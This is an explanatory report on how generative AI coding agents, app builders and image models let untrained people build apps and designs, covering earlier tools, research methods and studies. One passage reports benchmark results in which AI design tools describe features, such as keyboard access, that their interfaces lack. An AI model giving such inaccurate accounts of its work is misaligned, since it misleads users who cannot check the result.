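# How generative AI lets untrained people make software and visual design, and who gains

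## What the skill barrier was before generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, program code or images from a request in ordinary language. People who never studied programming or design now use it to make apps, websites, logos and illustrations. Some use coding agents, which are AI systems that independently write, run and correct code over many steps. Some never look at the code and judge the software only by how it runs, a practice that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named vibe coding in February 2025. How big a change this is depends on how high the skill barrier was before and how far older tools had already lowered it.

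A maker is anyone who produces software or visual design, for pay or not. An untrained maker has no education or work experience in the relevant field, which is programming for software and design for visual work. The skill barrier is the time and training a person needs before they can produce a usable result.

### Making an app by hand

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a web app that makes a personal medicine schedule for a patient who goes home after an operation with several prescriptions, as an example of software too small for a company to bother with. A nurse could explain on one sheet of paper what the app should do, but building it took much more skill.

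The front end, the part on the screen, normally needs three languages: HTML for the content, CSS for the look and JavaScript for the behaviour. The maker has to turn an instruction such as "four times a day for a week, then twice a day" into a rule that calculates dates and times, and the rule must also work for a patient who takes the first dose at nine in the evening. To keep users' information between visits, the app usually needs a back end, which is a program on a server with a database. The database has its own query language, often SQL, and someone has to decide what it stores and who may read it. Hosting the app involves renting the server, registering an address, setting up encryption and taking backups. The maker also has to learn to use an editor, read error messages and keep earlier copies of the code to undo bad changes.

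None of these items is very difficult on its own, but a beginner needs most of them before anyone else can use the result. When the page stays blank, the beginner cannot tell which one is at fault. A first programming course typically lasts a term and mainly teaches the language itself.

People who couldn't program could pay a developer instead. Suppose a developer charges $60 an hour and the medicine schedule takes four weeks. At 40 hours a week, the bill is $9,600 before any changes. A hotel chain can easily pay that for a booking system, but a hospital ward may have no budget for it. Ong and colleagues describe clinicians as having domain expertise (knowledge of the problem rather than of code) but mostly lacking programming skill, and often the money to hire a developer for a small project, so many small, useful programs were never written.

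### Making a design by hand

*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) divides interface design into structure (what the screen contains and how it is organised), styling (how it looks) and function (how it behaves in use). For the medicine schedule, somebody has to decide whether to list patients' doses by drug or by hour. The type must be large enough for a seventy-year-old who has just had eye surgery, and a colour-blind reader must be able to tell the colours apart. Somebody also has to work out what the app shows when a patient ticks the wrong dose.

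Print design and illustration required different skills. People had to learn to arrange things on a grid, choose typefaces and spacing, pick colours that would print well, and use professional programs such as Photoshop for photographs and Illustrator for line art. They could pick up the basics of the programs in weeks or months, but developing judgement took longer and learning to draw took longer still, so a small business that wanted a picture would often buy a stock image or pay an illustrator.

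Even a complete beginner notices a crash, but an untrained maker may look at a badly designed interface and see nothing wrong. Imteyaz and colleagues point out that an interface can run without errors and still have poor organisation, no coherent visual order or controls that some disabled people cannot use.

### Earlier attempts to lower the barrier

In 1959 a committee from computer manufacturers and US government agencies began to design COBOL, a business programming language that used English words for its commands. A manager can follow a line of COBOL such as MOVE PRICE TO TOTAL. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) quotes an early description of COBOL as "an English language programming system designed for non-professional programmers".

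A program can read like English and still be wrong. In early COBOL, a full stop ended an "if" instruction. Suppose a programmer wanted to show two messages if an account was overdrawn. If they put the full stop after the first message instead of the second, the computer would show the second message to every customer, though each sentence would still read as good English. *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, Shneiderman's 1985 review, which drew on interviews with 30 to 40 computer scientists and data processing professionals, noted that working programmers often missed that full stop. Friendlier wording (syntax) had not made it easier to get right what the instructions do (semantics). Shneiderman wrote that "the semantics of programming are at least as challenging as the syntax".

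COBOL let some new people into programming. According to Bunk's *Built to Last*, many programmers of the 1960s looked down on the language partly because it required neither deep knowledge of the hardware nor a computer science qualification. But the people who came in this way became programmers, and their employers still needed them. Shneiderman credits COBOL with helping business computing expand enormously, which increased demand for programmers.

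The promise of software without programmers came back in the early 1980s. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog history of such claims, describes James Martin's book *Application Development Without Programmers* and a British product named The Last One. Users of The Last One picked options from menus, and it generated the code. Its creator presented it as the last program that a human would have to write. According to the blog history, SQL, report builders and spreadsheets survived from that wave. They let people do more without a programmer but also created new kinds of work.

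Spreadsheets worked best of all for people without training. For *The spreadsheet interface*, Nardi and Miller (1990) interviewed eleven users in homes and offices to find out why people with little or no programming training used them so successfully. A beginner needs to understand only that a cell holds a value and that a formula relates cells to one another. SUM(C1:C8) adds eight numbers, where a traditional language of the time needed a loop, a counter and a variable for the running total. Most of the users needed fewer than ten functions. After five years of practice, one accountant had still not learned to repeat an operation over a range of cells, but managed well without this skill, which ordinary programming requires.

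Another of the eleven users had programmers available but preferred to build the business models alone. Explaining the job to a programmer would have required knowing in advance which variables mattered, and this user discovered them only by building. Clients who hire a specialist have the same problem and also pay a fee. Nardi and Miller recruited active spreadsheet users by referral, so they could not learn how many people had tried spreadsheets and given up.

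The small set of functions that made spreadsheets easy to use also confined them to what Nardi and Miller call "a restricted domain". A spreadsheet works well for a budget but poorly as a booking site. Mistakes were common too. In laboratory studies with close to a thousand participants, about 4% of cells were wrong on average. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance that 20 cells are all right is 44% (0.96²⁰). *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* mentions a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in one formula.

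The comparable step in design was desktop publishing. From 1985, an office with a Macintosh, a laser printer and the layout program PageMaker could compose a newsletter on screen and print it the same afternoon, work that had once gone to a typesetter. The software put text and pictures wherever the user dragged them, but the user still had to judge whether the page looked right, and newsletters with too many typefaces became common.

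Website templates dealt with this by taking decisions away from the user. A designer had already chosen the grid, fonts and colours, and the customer filled in the words and photographs. Imteyaz and colleagues note that people then had to stay within the structures and interactions the template offered. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Goree and colleagues, who found that websites grew more alike after 2007 and that a measure of the distance between layouts fell by over 30%. Goree and colleagues attributed most of the change to shared code libraries and frameworks, which professionals also use, so templates can explain only part of it.

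No-code tools extended the idea from looks to behaviour. The user drags a form onto the screen, connects it to a table and sets a rule such as "when someone submits this, send an email". O'Reilly's *Low-Code and the Democratization of Programming* traces these tools back to the spreadsheet, which also lets the user get a computation done without writing out a procedure. If the vendor has not supplied a feature, the user must do without it or turn to ordinary code. As with COBOL's English-like code, somebody still has to think through what happens when two customers book the same hour at the same moment.

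### How many people already programmed at work

Researchers call much of this activity end-user programming. Ko and colleagues define it as writing a program mainly for one's own use, as a teacher does with a spreadsheet of grades, whereas professionals write programs for other people. Because the definition depends on purpose, it also covers a veteran developer who writes a private script. Many end-user programmers are untrained, but not all.

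The definition also helps explain why so much of this software stayed on one person's computer. A grade sheet for one teacher needs little testing. Once fifty colleagues rely on it, its author has to plan for unforeseen uses, and bugs that never affected the author begin to matter.

The best-known estimate of the number of end-user programmers is from Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*. They used US labour statistics to project that 90 million Americans would use computers at work in 2012, and that over 55 million of them would use spreadsheets or databases. Another version of the work, *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, adds that over 13 million would describe themselves as programmers, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

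People usually repeat the 55 million figure, but it includes everyone who merely types lists into a spreadsheet. Sarkar, Borghouts and colleagues cite analyses in which as few as 7% of spreadsheets contained formulas, though that is a share of files and can't be applied directly to people. The 13 million figure is probably the better guide, although it is also a projection and depends on how people describe themselves. By either estimate, millions of people were programming at work without the job title well before generative AI.

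### What counts as a gain

Claims that AI benefits untrained people often combine three different benefits. The first is being able to make something at all, as with the nurse who could not build a medicine schedule and now has one that works. The second is earning money from it, which requires customers, who may pay very little for an app they could make themselves. The third goes to people who only buy or use the result, and who gain if it gets cheaper or better.

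These gains need not arrive together, and one person's gain can be another's loss. Suppose a café owner who would once have paid a designer $300 for a logo now makes one in an evening with an image generator. The owner can do something new and has saved $300, minus the value of the evening, but has earned nothing as a designer. The designer, who has lost $300 of income, is an incumbent, meaning a worker or seller who was in the market before AI tools reached it. Whether this change looks like a success or a harm depends on whether a study counts new makers or measures designers' incomes.

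### How researchers measure the effects

An imaginary marketplace for freelancers can show how the main study designs work. Illustrators on it earn $1,000 a month on average. A year after image generators arrive, they earn $850 a month. AI may not have caused the $150 drop, because earnings may have fallen across the whole marketplace for other reasons.

Difference-in-differences checks for this by comparing the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that the new tools did not reach. Suppose wedding photographers on the same site went from $1,000 to $960. The estimate is then

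(850 − 1,000) − (960 − 1,000) = −150 + 40 = −110.

So AI cost illustrators $110 a month and general conditions cost them the other $40, but only if they would also have lost $40 without image generators. Researchers check whether the two groups' earnings moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but it is still unproven for the year in question. The $110 estimate is also too low if some illustrators switch to photography and push prices down there, because AI then caused part of the $40 loss too. And an average over people who still sell leaves out the illustrators who quit.

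A matched event study suits cases where people take up a tool at different times, such as when one illustrator starts using an image generator in March and another in August. The researcher treats each person's starting month as month zero, pairs each with a non-user who had similar earnings and output beforehand, and tracks the gap between them month by month. If the gap is steady before month zero and widens afterwards, the tool is a plausible cause. However, researchers can match people only on what the data record. An illustrator who leaves a day job in the same month as taking up AI would probably have sold more anyway, and matching can't account for this if the data don't include the job change.

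In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the tool. With enough participants, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured, so it is the best of these designs for establishing cause. It is weaker on what happens outside the experiment, because many experiments last hours or weeks and use tasks that the researcher picked. Giving a tool to 100 illustrators out of 10,000 also shows what it does for a few people with an advantage, but not what happens to prices once all 10,000 have it. With any design, results from last year's tool may not apply to this year's.

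Usage data, the records of who used a tool and how much, are good for showing how many people do something and which things tend to occur together, but much worse for showing why. If the illustrators who use AI most also earn most, the tool may have raised their earnings, or busy illustrators may have more reason to pay for it.

Correlations from tests have the same weakness. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had 100 university students build small apps by prompting an AI agent on a purpose-built platform that hid the code. The students' scores correlated with their achievement in computer science at 0.39 and with their writing skill at 0.29, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in scores associated with each factor alone, about 15% and 8%. The link with computer science held up after the researchers controlled for general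 reasoning ability, so that ability is less likely to be the explanation. But students who enjoy computers may both study harder and spend more of their spare time experimenting with AI, which could also produce the correlation. The researchers leave it to controlled studies to test whether a computer science course would make someone better at vibe coding.

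## How a plain-language request becomes an app, an interface or an image

Thorgeirsson and colleagues ran an experiment in which students built apps without seeing the code. This would have been impossible in 2022, because the AI coding tools then on sale were designed for people who were already writing the program.

### Three generations of coding tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into three generations, starting with autocomplete. In June 2022 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. The programmer still had to know which file to open, how to begin and whether the suggestion was right, so a nurse who couldn't program could not use it to make a medicine schedule.

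ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and could write a whole web page on request. Its users had to copy the code into the right file, run it and paste any error message back into the chat. Demirer and colleagues don't treat chatbots as a separate generation, partly because people use them for much besides code.

Interactive agents, which arrived in early 2025, made the copying unnecessary. The agent opens the project's files, edits several of them, runs the program and tries again, while the developer watches and approves the changes. With an autonomous agent, the developer hands over a task and comes back later. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025 that works on a computer in the cloud and returns a set of changes for a person to review. Many products now work both ways, so the difference is mostly how closely somebody supervises.

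Each generation increased developers' code output far more than their number of releases (packaged versions for others to use). Demirer and colleagues studied developers on GitHub and left out services such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who aren't developers.

### Where vibe coding came from

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called English "the hot new programming language" soon after ChatGPT came out, according to Communications of the ACM. In a February 2025 post, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) reproduces, Karpathy introduced vibe coding, where the idea is to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy described talking to an agent by voice, accepting every change unread and pasting in error messages without comment. When the agent couldn't fix a bug, Karpathy worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away.

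Karpathy could read the code but chose not to, a choice untrained makers don't have. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, uses the term in Karpathy's sense and recommends the practice mainly for disposable programs with few users.

Other writers use the term more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and found no agreement on how much someone can check the code and still be vibe coding. Its minimum definition requires only that a person states the intent mainly in ordinary language and that a language model writes and revises the code. By that definition, a senior engineer who reads every line is also vibe coding. Karpathy's stricter definition fits untrained makers much better.

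### What a coding agent does with a request

A coding agent combines a language model, which takes in text and produces text, with an ordinary program that carries out the instructions in the model's output. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains how the two work together in OpenAI's agent Codex.

Suppose the nurse types "make a web page that turns a patient's prescriptions into a daily medicine schedule". The program combines this sentence with standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as one for running commands on the computer, and sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either a message for the nurse or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model. A single request can take hundreds of these rounds, which stop when the model returns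 a message, such as a question for the nurse or a report that the work is finished.

The nurse's sentence leaves out many details, such as whether the page should save the prescriptions for the next day and whether the patient or the ward staff should enter them. Some tools ask about such details before they build. Lovable, which builds web apps from a chat, has a Plan mode that often starts with clarifying questions and changes no code. If the details remain unspecified, the model fills them in with what is usual in similar software. That works well for the position of a menu, but not for a rule that only one ward follows, because other software is unlikely to include it.

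The agent also has to pick a framework (ready-written code that gives an app its basic structure) and often a database, a login service and a host. The company Amplifying gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no products. Edwin Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* attributes the choice to a mixture of the model's training data, the environment it runs in, the influence of vendors and settings that users can change, rather than to a hidden list of preferences, as many developers suppose. The agent then installs what it has picked. A trained developer might object, but the nurse probably won't notice that there was a choice.

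Next the agent writes the files and runs them. Suppose the first version shows a blank page because the code uses the list of medicines before creating it. The browser records an error with a file name and a line number. The agent reads the error, corrects the order and reloads the page. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a similar example, in which a user asks Claude to fix failing tests (small programs that check whether a larger one gives the right answers). Claude might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the files involved, edit them and run the tests again.

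This loop works well for faults that produce an error message. If the schedule puts a patient's fourth dose at three in the morning, no error appears, because the arithmetic is valid. A test would catch the mistake only if somebody had put the correct time into it, and here the nurse is the one who knows it.

Long projects can also outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. For example, if a nurse's first message said that two kinds of eye drops need a gap between them, that rule could be missing from the text the model receives after a long afternoon of changes. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session.

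### What an app builder adds

An agent like Claude Code can leave its user with a folder of files and no website. An app builder is a web service that runs an agent and hosts the result. Lovable and Google AI Studio both worked this way in late 2026.

In Google's version, the user enters a description of the app in a box, and a working preview appears beside the chat while the tool generates the files. To change part of the screen, the user can highlight it and describe the change without knowing what programmers call that part. Lovable has a similar feature for adjusting layout and styling by hand.

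The agent builds an interface partly from ready-made parts called components. Lovable, for example, builds its pages with React, a widely used interface framework, and the component collections shadcn/ui and Radix UI. For a component such as a drop-down menu, other programmers have already worked out how it should open, close and respond to the keyboard. The agent can still combine well-made components into a confusing screen.

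A Lovable tutorial shows how to build a customer-management app, including its database and logins, entirely from prompts. The user asks for the app to store each client's name, email, phone number and notes, and Lovable creates the database tables. The user then asks for a required login with a Google sign-in button, and later for contract uploads and an email at seven each morning summarizing the day's follow-ups. Google AI Studio provides databases and logins through Google's Firebase service, and Google says the AI Studio agent handles the whole set-up.

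Publishing an app on Lovable takes two clicks. The company suggests a web address, supplies the encryption and runs automatic security checks. If the checks find a critical problem, the user can usually still press "Publish anyway". By default, anyone with the link can open the published app.

### Why a screen is code and a picture is not

If someone asks an app builder for a clinic's home page with a photograph at the top, a language model may write the page as code while an image model makes the photograph.

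The page has to be code because it has to respond. A picture of a button does nothing when a patient presses it. The page must also show each patient's own medicines, rearrange itself on a phone and give a blind user's screen reader some text to read aloud. Programmers have long written pages like this as text, so language models had plenty of examples to learn from. Code is also easy to change. Turning a button blue may take one altered line, and the rest of the page stays the same.

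Models can now write interactive interfaces on the spot. Xie and Xie (2026), in *Software as Content*, cite work by Leviathan and colleagues in which people overwhelmingly preferred a model's interactive pages to its formatted text. They also describe a more cautious method, in which the model produces only a structured list of the parts the screen needs and a conventional program builds the screen from it. Google's A2UI format works this way, so the user's device doesn't have to run unfamiliar code.

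A photograph that measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of a million coloured dots, and no practical description in words would fix the colour of each. Simple icons are easier to specify because a format called SVG stores shapes as text, and a language model can write a plain logo in it.

### How an image model makes a picture

Many image models use a method called diffusion. Developers take a huge number of captioned pictures and add random speckle, called noise, in amounts ranging from slight to enough to hide the picture completely. They then train the model to estimate the noise in each noisy picture, given the caption. To do this well for "a ginger cat on a sofa", the model has to learn how ginger cats and sofas usually look.

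To make a new picture, one model turns the user's request into numbers. An image model then starts with pure static and uses those numbers to estimate which part of it is noise. The computer removes some of that noise and repeats the process, often 20 to 50 times. Rough areas of light and dark appear first, then outlines, then fine details such as fur.

Many systems strengthen the effect of the words by making two estimates at each step, one with the request and one without it, and exaggerating the difference:

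estimate used = without + *w* × (with − without)

Suppose the estimate at one point in the picture is 0.2 without the request and 0.3 with it. If *w* is 7, the computer uses 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. A higher *w* keeps the picture closer to the request, but a very high *w* produces harsh, unnatural colours.

This takes a lot of computing, so Stable Diffusion, a model released in 2022, worked on a compressed version of the picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, while the compressed version contained 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. This let people run the model at home on a good graphics card. Some newer systems work differently, such as the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

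Editing a picture is less exact than editing code. Suppose the café owner likes a generated logo but wants a green cup. If the owner changes the prompt and generates again, the model normally starts from fresh static, so everything else in the logo may change along with the cup. The owner can instead mark the cup and have the model redraw only that area, a technique called inpainting. Many current tools also accept the picture with an instruction such as "make the cup green and keep the rest", though small details elsewhere may shift.

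Whichever method the owner uses, the result is usually a flat grid of pixels. Nobody can click on the café's name in the logo and retype it, and it will blur if a sign maker enlarges it to two metres. Professional designers normally deliver a logo as shapes that stay sharp at any size.

### A school-trips app in Romanian

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) follows one app from request to testing. Cristina Mancas, who teaches primary school children in Bucharest, wanted an app to manage class trips. She was not a trained software maker, but she was skilled at using applications built in Microsoft Access, a database program, and had made more than 20 projects in an online Google AI course she had completed. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, is a database academic who had built her earlier apps.

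Their specification was one long message in Romanian. Each class had to have 10 to 27 pupils, all born after 2013 and at least six years old when they enrolled, and a pupil could belong to only one class a year. Only pupils from the class going on a trip could sign up for it. The app had to list everyone who had not paid by the day before the trip, and total the trips and pupils by class, school and year. The message also specified a dark navy blue menu. Christian Mancas contributed four technical requirements, including how the tables refer to one another. The pair deliberately left out some details, such as what distinguishes one trip from another, to see what the tool would do.

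Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, and publishing it took another three. Christian Mancas spent about four hours making an Access version by hand. The generated app had nine properly linked tables, excellent Romanian throughout and sample data with real schools and tourist sights. The form for enrolling a pupil listed only children who were old enough and had no class that year. It also had a search box for pupils that nobody had requested.

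Testing then took more than 24 hours of work. Christian Mancas examined the database design and the backup file, and Cristina Mancas tried out how the app behaved. Some of the faults they found went against the specification:

- The calendar refused birth dates before 2013, but a user could type in any date, even one in the future.
- The on-screen list of pupils who had not paid showed everyone on the trip.
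- In the table of trip totals, the headings had slipped one column to the left of the figures.
- The pair had asked for an Access application and got a website that imitated one.

Other faults involved rules missing from the specification. A class could book the same trip twice on the same day. Cristina Mancas was also able to move a 2025 class's visit to a monastery to 2030, and then to the year 1. The app's financial report still listed that trip, with six pupils and 720 lei to collect. Any teacher would know that a class travels during its own school year, but the specification didn't include that rule. Smaller annoyances included long lists in no particular order.

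Mancas and Mancas conclude that the app enforced every rule they asked for, which doesn't fit their own finding about typed dates. They also complain that users can't download the app or change its database queries. But Google describes a tab for editing the code and a button for downloading it, so Mancas and Mancas may have missed these or wanted something simpler.

In the paper's introduction, the pair mention fixing the bugs, but they report no repaired version. They were still sorting the faults into a list to give to Google AI Studio and left the outcome for a later paper. So far they have an impressive first version with known errors, and they don't describe any teacher using it to run a real trip.

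This case shows that in September 2026 a teacher with no programming background, writing in Romanian, could get a running database app within minutes, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The people who reported the case also wrote the request, tested the app and judged it. They describe only one build, and a second might have had different faults. We also can't tell how the app would have turned out without the database expert's four requirements. The 24 hours are hard to generalise because people testing for publication are probably more thorough than a teacher with a deadline. Much of the literature has similar limits. Of the 146 sources that Siddeeq and colleagues classed as directly about vibe coding, 45 were experience reports and 58 were empirical studies or tool evaluations.

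### What is left of the skill barrier

An AI app builder now supplies most of the programming and hosting skills that a beginner once had to learn to make a small app, and its agent handles many of the error messages.

Somebody still has to decide what the app should do. The trip in the year 1 came from a missing rule, which a professional programmer might have left out too. Once someone had thought of the rule, it was easy to state in ordinary language. Because a new version takes minutes, makers can discover some requirements by trying things out, as Nardi and Miller's spreadsheet users did, but they have to come across the problem first.

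Checking has become a larger share of the work. Lovable's agent can open the app in a browser, click the buttons and fill in the forms, but most of these tests run only when the user asks for them. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a "like" button, where the agent makes the change, runs the tests and hands it over for the user to check by hand. Cristina Mancas found the impossible trip dates by knowing about school trips and patiently trying silly values, which took no programming, but she relied on a database expert to judge the quality of the tables.

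Maintenance starts once other people depend on the app. If the limit on class sizes changes, someone must request the new rule, check that nothing else has broken and publish again. There are also running costs, since an app that uses Lovable's built-in database needs credits in its owner's account to keep working. In May 2026 Lovable moved new projects to a different default framework but left older projects on the previous one, according to Real Python's *Lovable*. Someone with two apps may therefore have to maintain code in two frameworks without having chosen either. Google makes the owner responsible for an app's behaviour and for all the data it handles, whether or not the owner can read the code.

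## How good interfaces and images are when their makers have no design training

Cristina Mancas's knowledge of school trips helped her test an app's rules, but that kind of knowledge is little help in judging a design. Many interface faults appear only when someone makes a mistake, wants to go back or can't use a mouse.

### Explanations that don't match the interface

Many AI design tools explain the interfaces they produce. The explanation covers the layout, the colours and often the needs of disabled users, and a reader without training may take it as proof that the interface handles these well. Imteyaz and colleagues call an explanation "design theater" when it sounds professional but has little to do with the finished interface. To measure this, they gave 24 tasks to each of five tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt) on default settings, and published the results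 for the 120 interfaces in July 2026.

Eight tasks were mainly about structure, eight about styling and eight about function. Each prompt described a situation and its users but named no design principles, because untrained makers usually write requests that way. One of the simpler functional tasks was to make a reservation page where a customer picks a date and time, enters details and confirms.

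The first of the benchmark's three metrics, the Thinking Fidelity Score, measures how much of the explanation is true. Two evaluators compared every checkable statement with the interface and gave it 1 if the tool had carried it out, 0.5 if it had done so partly and 0 if it had not. The score is the average. Suppose a tool describes its medicine schedule as "a responsive three-column grid with accessible contrast ratios and keyboard-navigable tabs", a phrase that Imteyaz and colleagues use as an example. The three columns are there and rearrange themselves on a phone, which earns 1. The main text is dark enough to read, but the notes on side effects are pale grey, which earns 0.5. The tabs for morning, afternoon and evening open with a mouse, but the keyboard skips them, which earns 0. The score is

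(1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

The nurse who requested this page would click on the tabs, see that they work, and have no reason to doubt the explanation. But a patient who cannot use a mouse because of a tremor could not open the tab that lists the evening doses.

The five tools scored 0.75 on average, so about 25% of the stated design reasons were missing from the interfaces. For functional tasks, 34% were missing. Because partly fulfilled reasons count as half, the share missing entirely may be below 25%, and the share missing at least in part may be above it.

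The second metric, the Principle Adherence Score, measures whether the interface does what its users need, regardless of the explanation. Imteyaz and colleagues built two established design principles into each task, such as preventing errors or letting people undo an action. An interface scores 0 if it follows neither principle, 0.5 if it follows one and 1 if it follows both. For example, a reservation page that accepts a booking for yesterday would not meet the principle of preventing errors.

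| Tool | Explanation carried out, all tasks | Explanation carried out, functional tasks | Principles followed, all tasks | Principles followed, functional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Bolt | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Claude's functional interfaces matched their explanations better than any other tool's, but they scored only 0.06 for following design principles, which means they followed one of the 16 principles in the eight functional tasks. An accurate explanation therefore doesn't guarantee a good design, because it may leave out what users need most.

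The third metric, the Design Homogeneity Index, measures similarity in overall look, colour and layout among the five tools' interfaces for the same task. It is relevant to originality rather than to how well an interface works.

These scores probably make the tools look worse than they are in everyday use. Each tool had one attempt at each task, and nobody asked for corrections. A maker can normally ask for a missing undo button, but only after noticing that it is missing. Imteyaz and colleagues also barred outside code libraries to keep the results comparable. This ruled out the ready-made components that some of the tools normally use, which often come with working keyboard controls.

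### How people rate the screens

In *Usable but Conventional*, Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026) asked 92 students, nearly all of them in computer science, to each rate ten prototypes of a desktop system that suggests teaching activities for autistic students. The raters weren't told who or what had made each prototype. Five AI tools (UX Pilot, Uizard, Stitch, Lovable and Magic Patterns) each produced one from the same one-sentence prompt, and a researcher with experience in interface design made the other five without AI.

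The questionnaire had eight pairs of opposite adjectives, each rated from −3 to +3, with scores between −0.8 and +0.8 counted as neutral. Four pairs, such as "confusing/clear", measured practical quality, and the other four, such as "boring/exciting", measured how stimulating and original the design felt.

In these ratings, the AI tools did about as well as one experienced person. Averaging the published overall scores gives 0.43 for the AI prototypes and 0.37 for the human ones, and the averages for practical quality are about 1.0 and 1.1. UX Pilot's prototype had the highest overall score (0.72), followed by one of the researcher's (0.70). The researcher also made the two lowest-scoring prototypes.

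In the study by Romero and colleagues, students found the researcher's designs at least as conventional as the AI prototypes. On the pair "conventional/inventive", the human designs averaged −0.5 and the AI ones −0.4. These scores give little reason to single out AI, although the paper concludes that AI tools tend to reproduce conventional patterns. The researcher was the only human designer in the comparison, so we can't tell whether another would have scored higher.

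The students also saw only still pictures. A page with no way to undo a mistake looks the same in a picture as a page that has an undo option, so these ratings can't reveal most of the functional faults that Imteyaz and colleagues found. The two results are quite consistent, since AI tools produce screens that look clear but cause problems when people use them.

The results of other comparisons depend heavily on what the AI interface is compared with. In *AI Prototyper* (2026), ten practitioners rated interface prototypes on a nine-point scale without knowing how they were made. Those made with an AI plugin for the design program Figma averaged 7.1 for visual design, and those made by hand averaged 4.1. But the practitioners rated every prototype, finished or not, so some of the handmade ones may have been incomplete. *Generative UI* (2026) set a higher standard by including websites that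 human experts built for each request. Users preferred the AI interfaces to plain text and to the top Google result, but not to the experts' websites.

Designers can also improve what an AI tool produces. In *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12 people with design experience corrected an interface generator's output so that the system could learn from their changes. In a blind rating, the participants preferred the results to those of a strong automatic version. But each was judging a generator adjusted to their own taste, so other people might not have agreed.

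### Non-designers using a professional tool

Most of these studies tested tools with prompts that researchers had written. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which people did the work themselves. They recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but don't normally design the screens. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which changes a design in response to written requests. The other half edited the design by hand.

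Everyone worked on the same social media app. They had to make a dark version of it, add an entry to a settings menu, and create a panel that opens when someone clicks the comments icon. A moderator stopped timing once the result matched a picture of the finished design.

The panel was the hardest task, and the tool raised the share of managers who finished it by an estimated 38 percentage points. Across all managers, 56% finished, which implies roughly 37% without the tool and 75% with it. About 90% of the designers finished, and the tool hardly changed that. Managers who had the tool also had a higher opinion of their own work, although such opinions are weak evidence of quality.

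The managers in this experiment didn't have to decide whether the app needed a comments panel, where to put it or what it should contain, because somebody else had already made those decisions. The results show that Figma Make helps people carry out a design they can see, but not that it helps them come up with one. The managers used Figma at least once a month and had at least two years' experience in their jobs, so they knew more about interfaces than most untrained makers do. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool.

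### Artists and laypeople with the same image generator

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of training more directly, for pictures. In this preregistered experiment (the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance), 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople used the same image generator. The artists had worked in visual art for an average of 22 years. The researchers matched the laypeople to them by education level and by whether English was their first language, since everyone had to write prompts in English.

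In the copying task, participants looked at a picture and wrote a prompt to reproduce it as closely as possible. They had two minutes and a limit of 30 words. The generator made four variants, and the participant had 30 seconds to choose the best. Each person did this for four pictures.

In the creative task, participants instead had to make an image as different as possible from the one shown, without changing the opening words of the prompt. If those words were "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper", a participant could go on to describe the car as a small toy in a jungle.

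To score the results, the researchers used a model called CLIP, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A high score was good in the copying task and a low one in the creative task.

The artists did slightly better at both tasks. Their copies scored about 0.9, and the laypeople's scored 0.03 lower. In the creative task, the artists' images were 0.02 further from the original than the laypeople's. Whether someone was an artist explained only about 3% of the variation in the copying scores and 1% in the creative scores. The artists had used AI more before the experiment, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for that.

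The wording of their prompts may explain some of the artists' lead. Artists were more likely to name a style, and prompts that named a style or described the setting tended to do better. Specific descriptions of the subject were riskier because a wrong detail could make the picture less like the target.

The researchers had also expected the artists to choose better than laypeople among the four variants, but found no difference. The variants were very alike, with average similarities of 0.93 and 0.91 in the two tasks, so this result doesn't show that laypeople can choose as well as artists when the options differ more.

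Eisenmann and colleagues then gave the same tasks to an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, which wrote prompts for the same image generator. GPT-4o did about as well as the artists at copying and, on average, better in the creative task. The best individual results in both tasks came from people, and the pictures from GPT-4o's prompts were less varied than the artists'.

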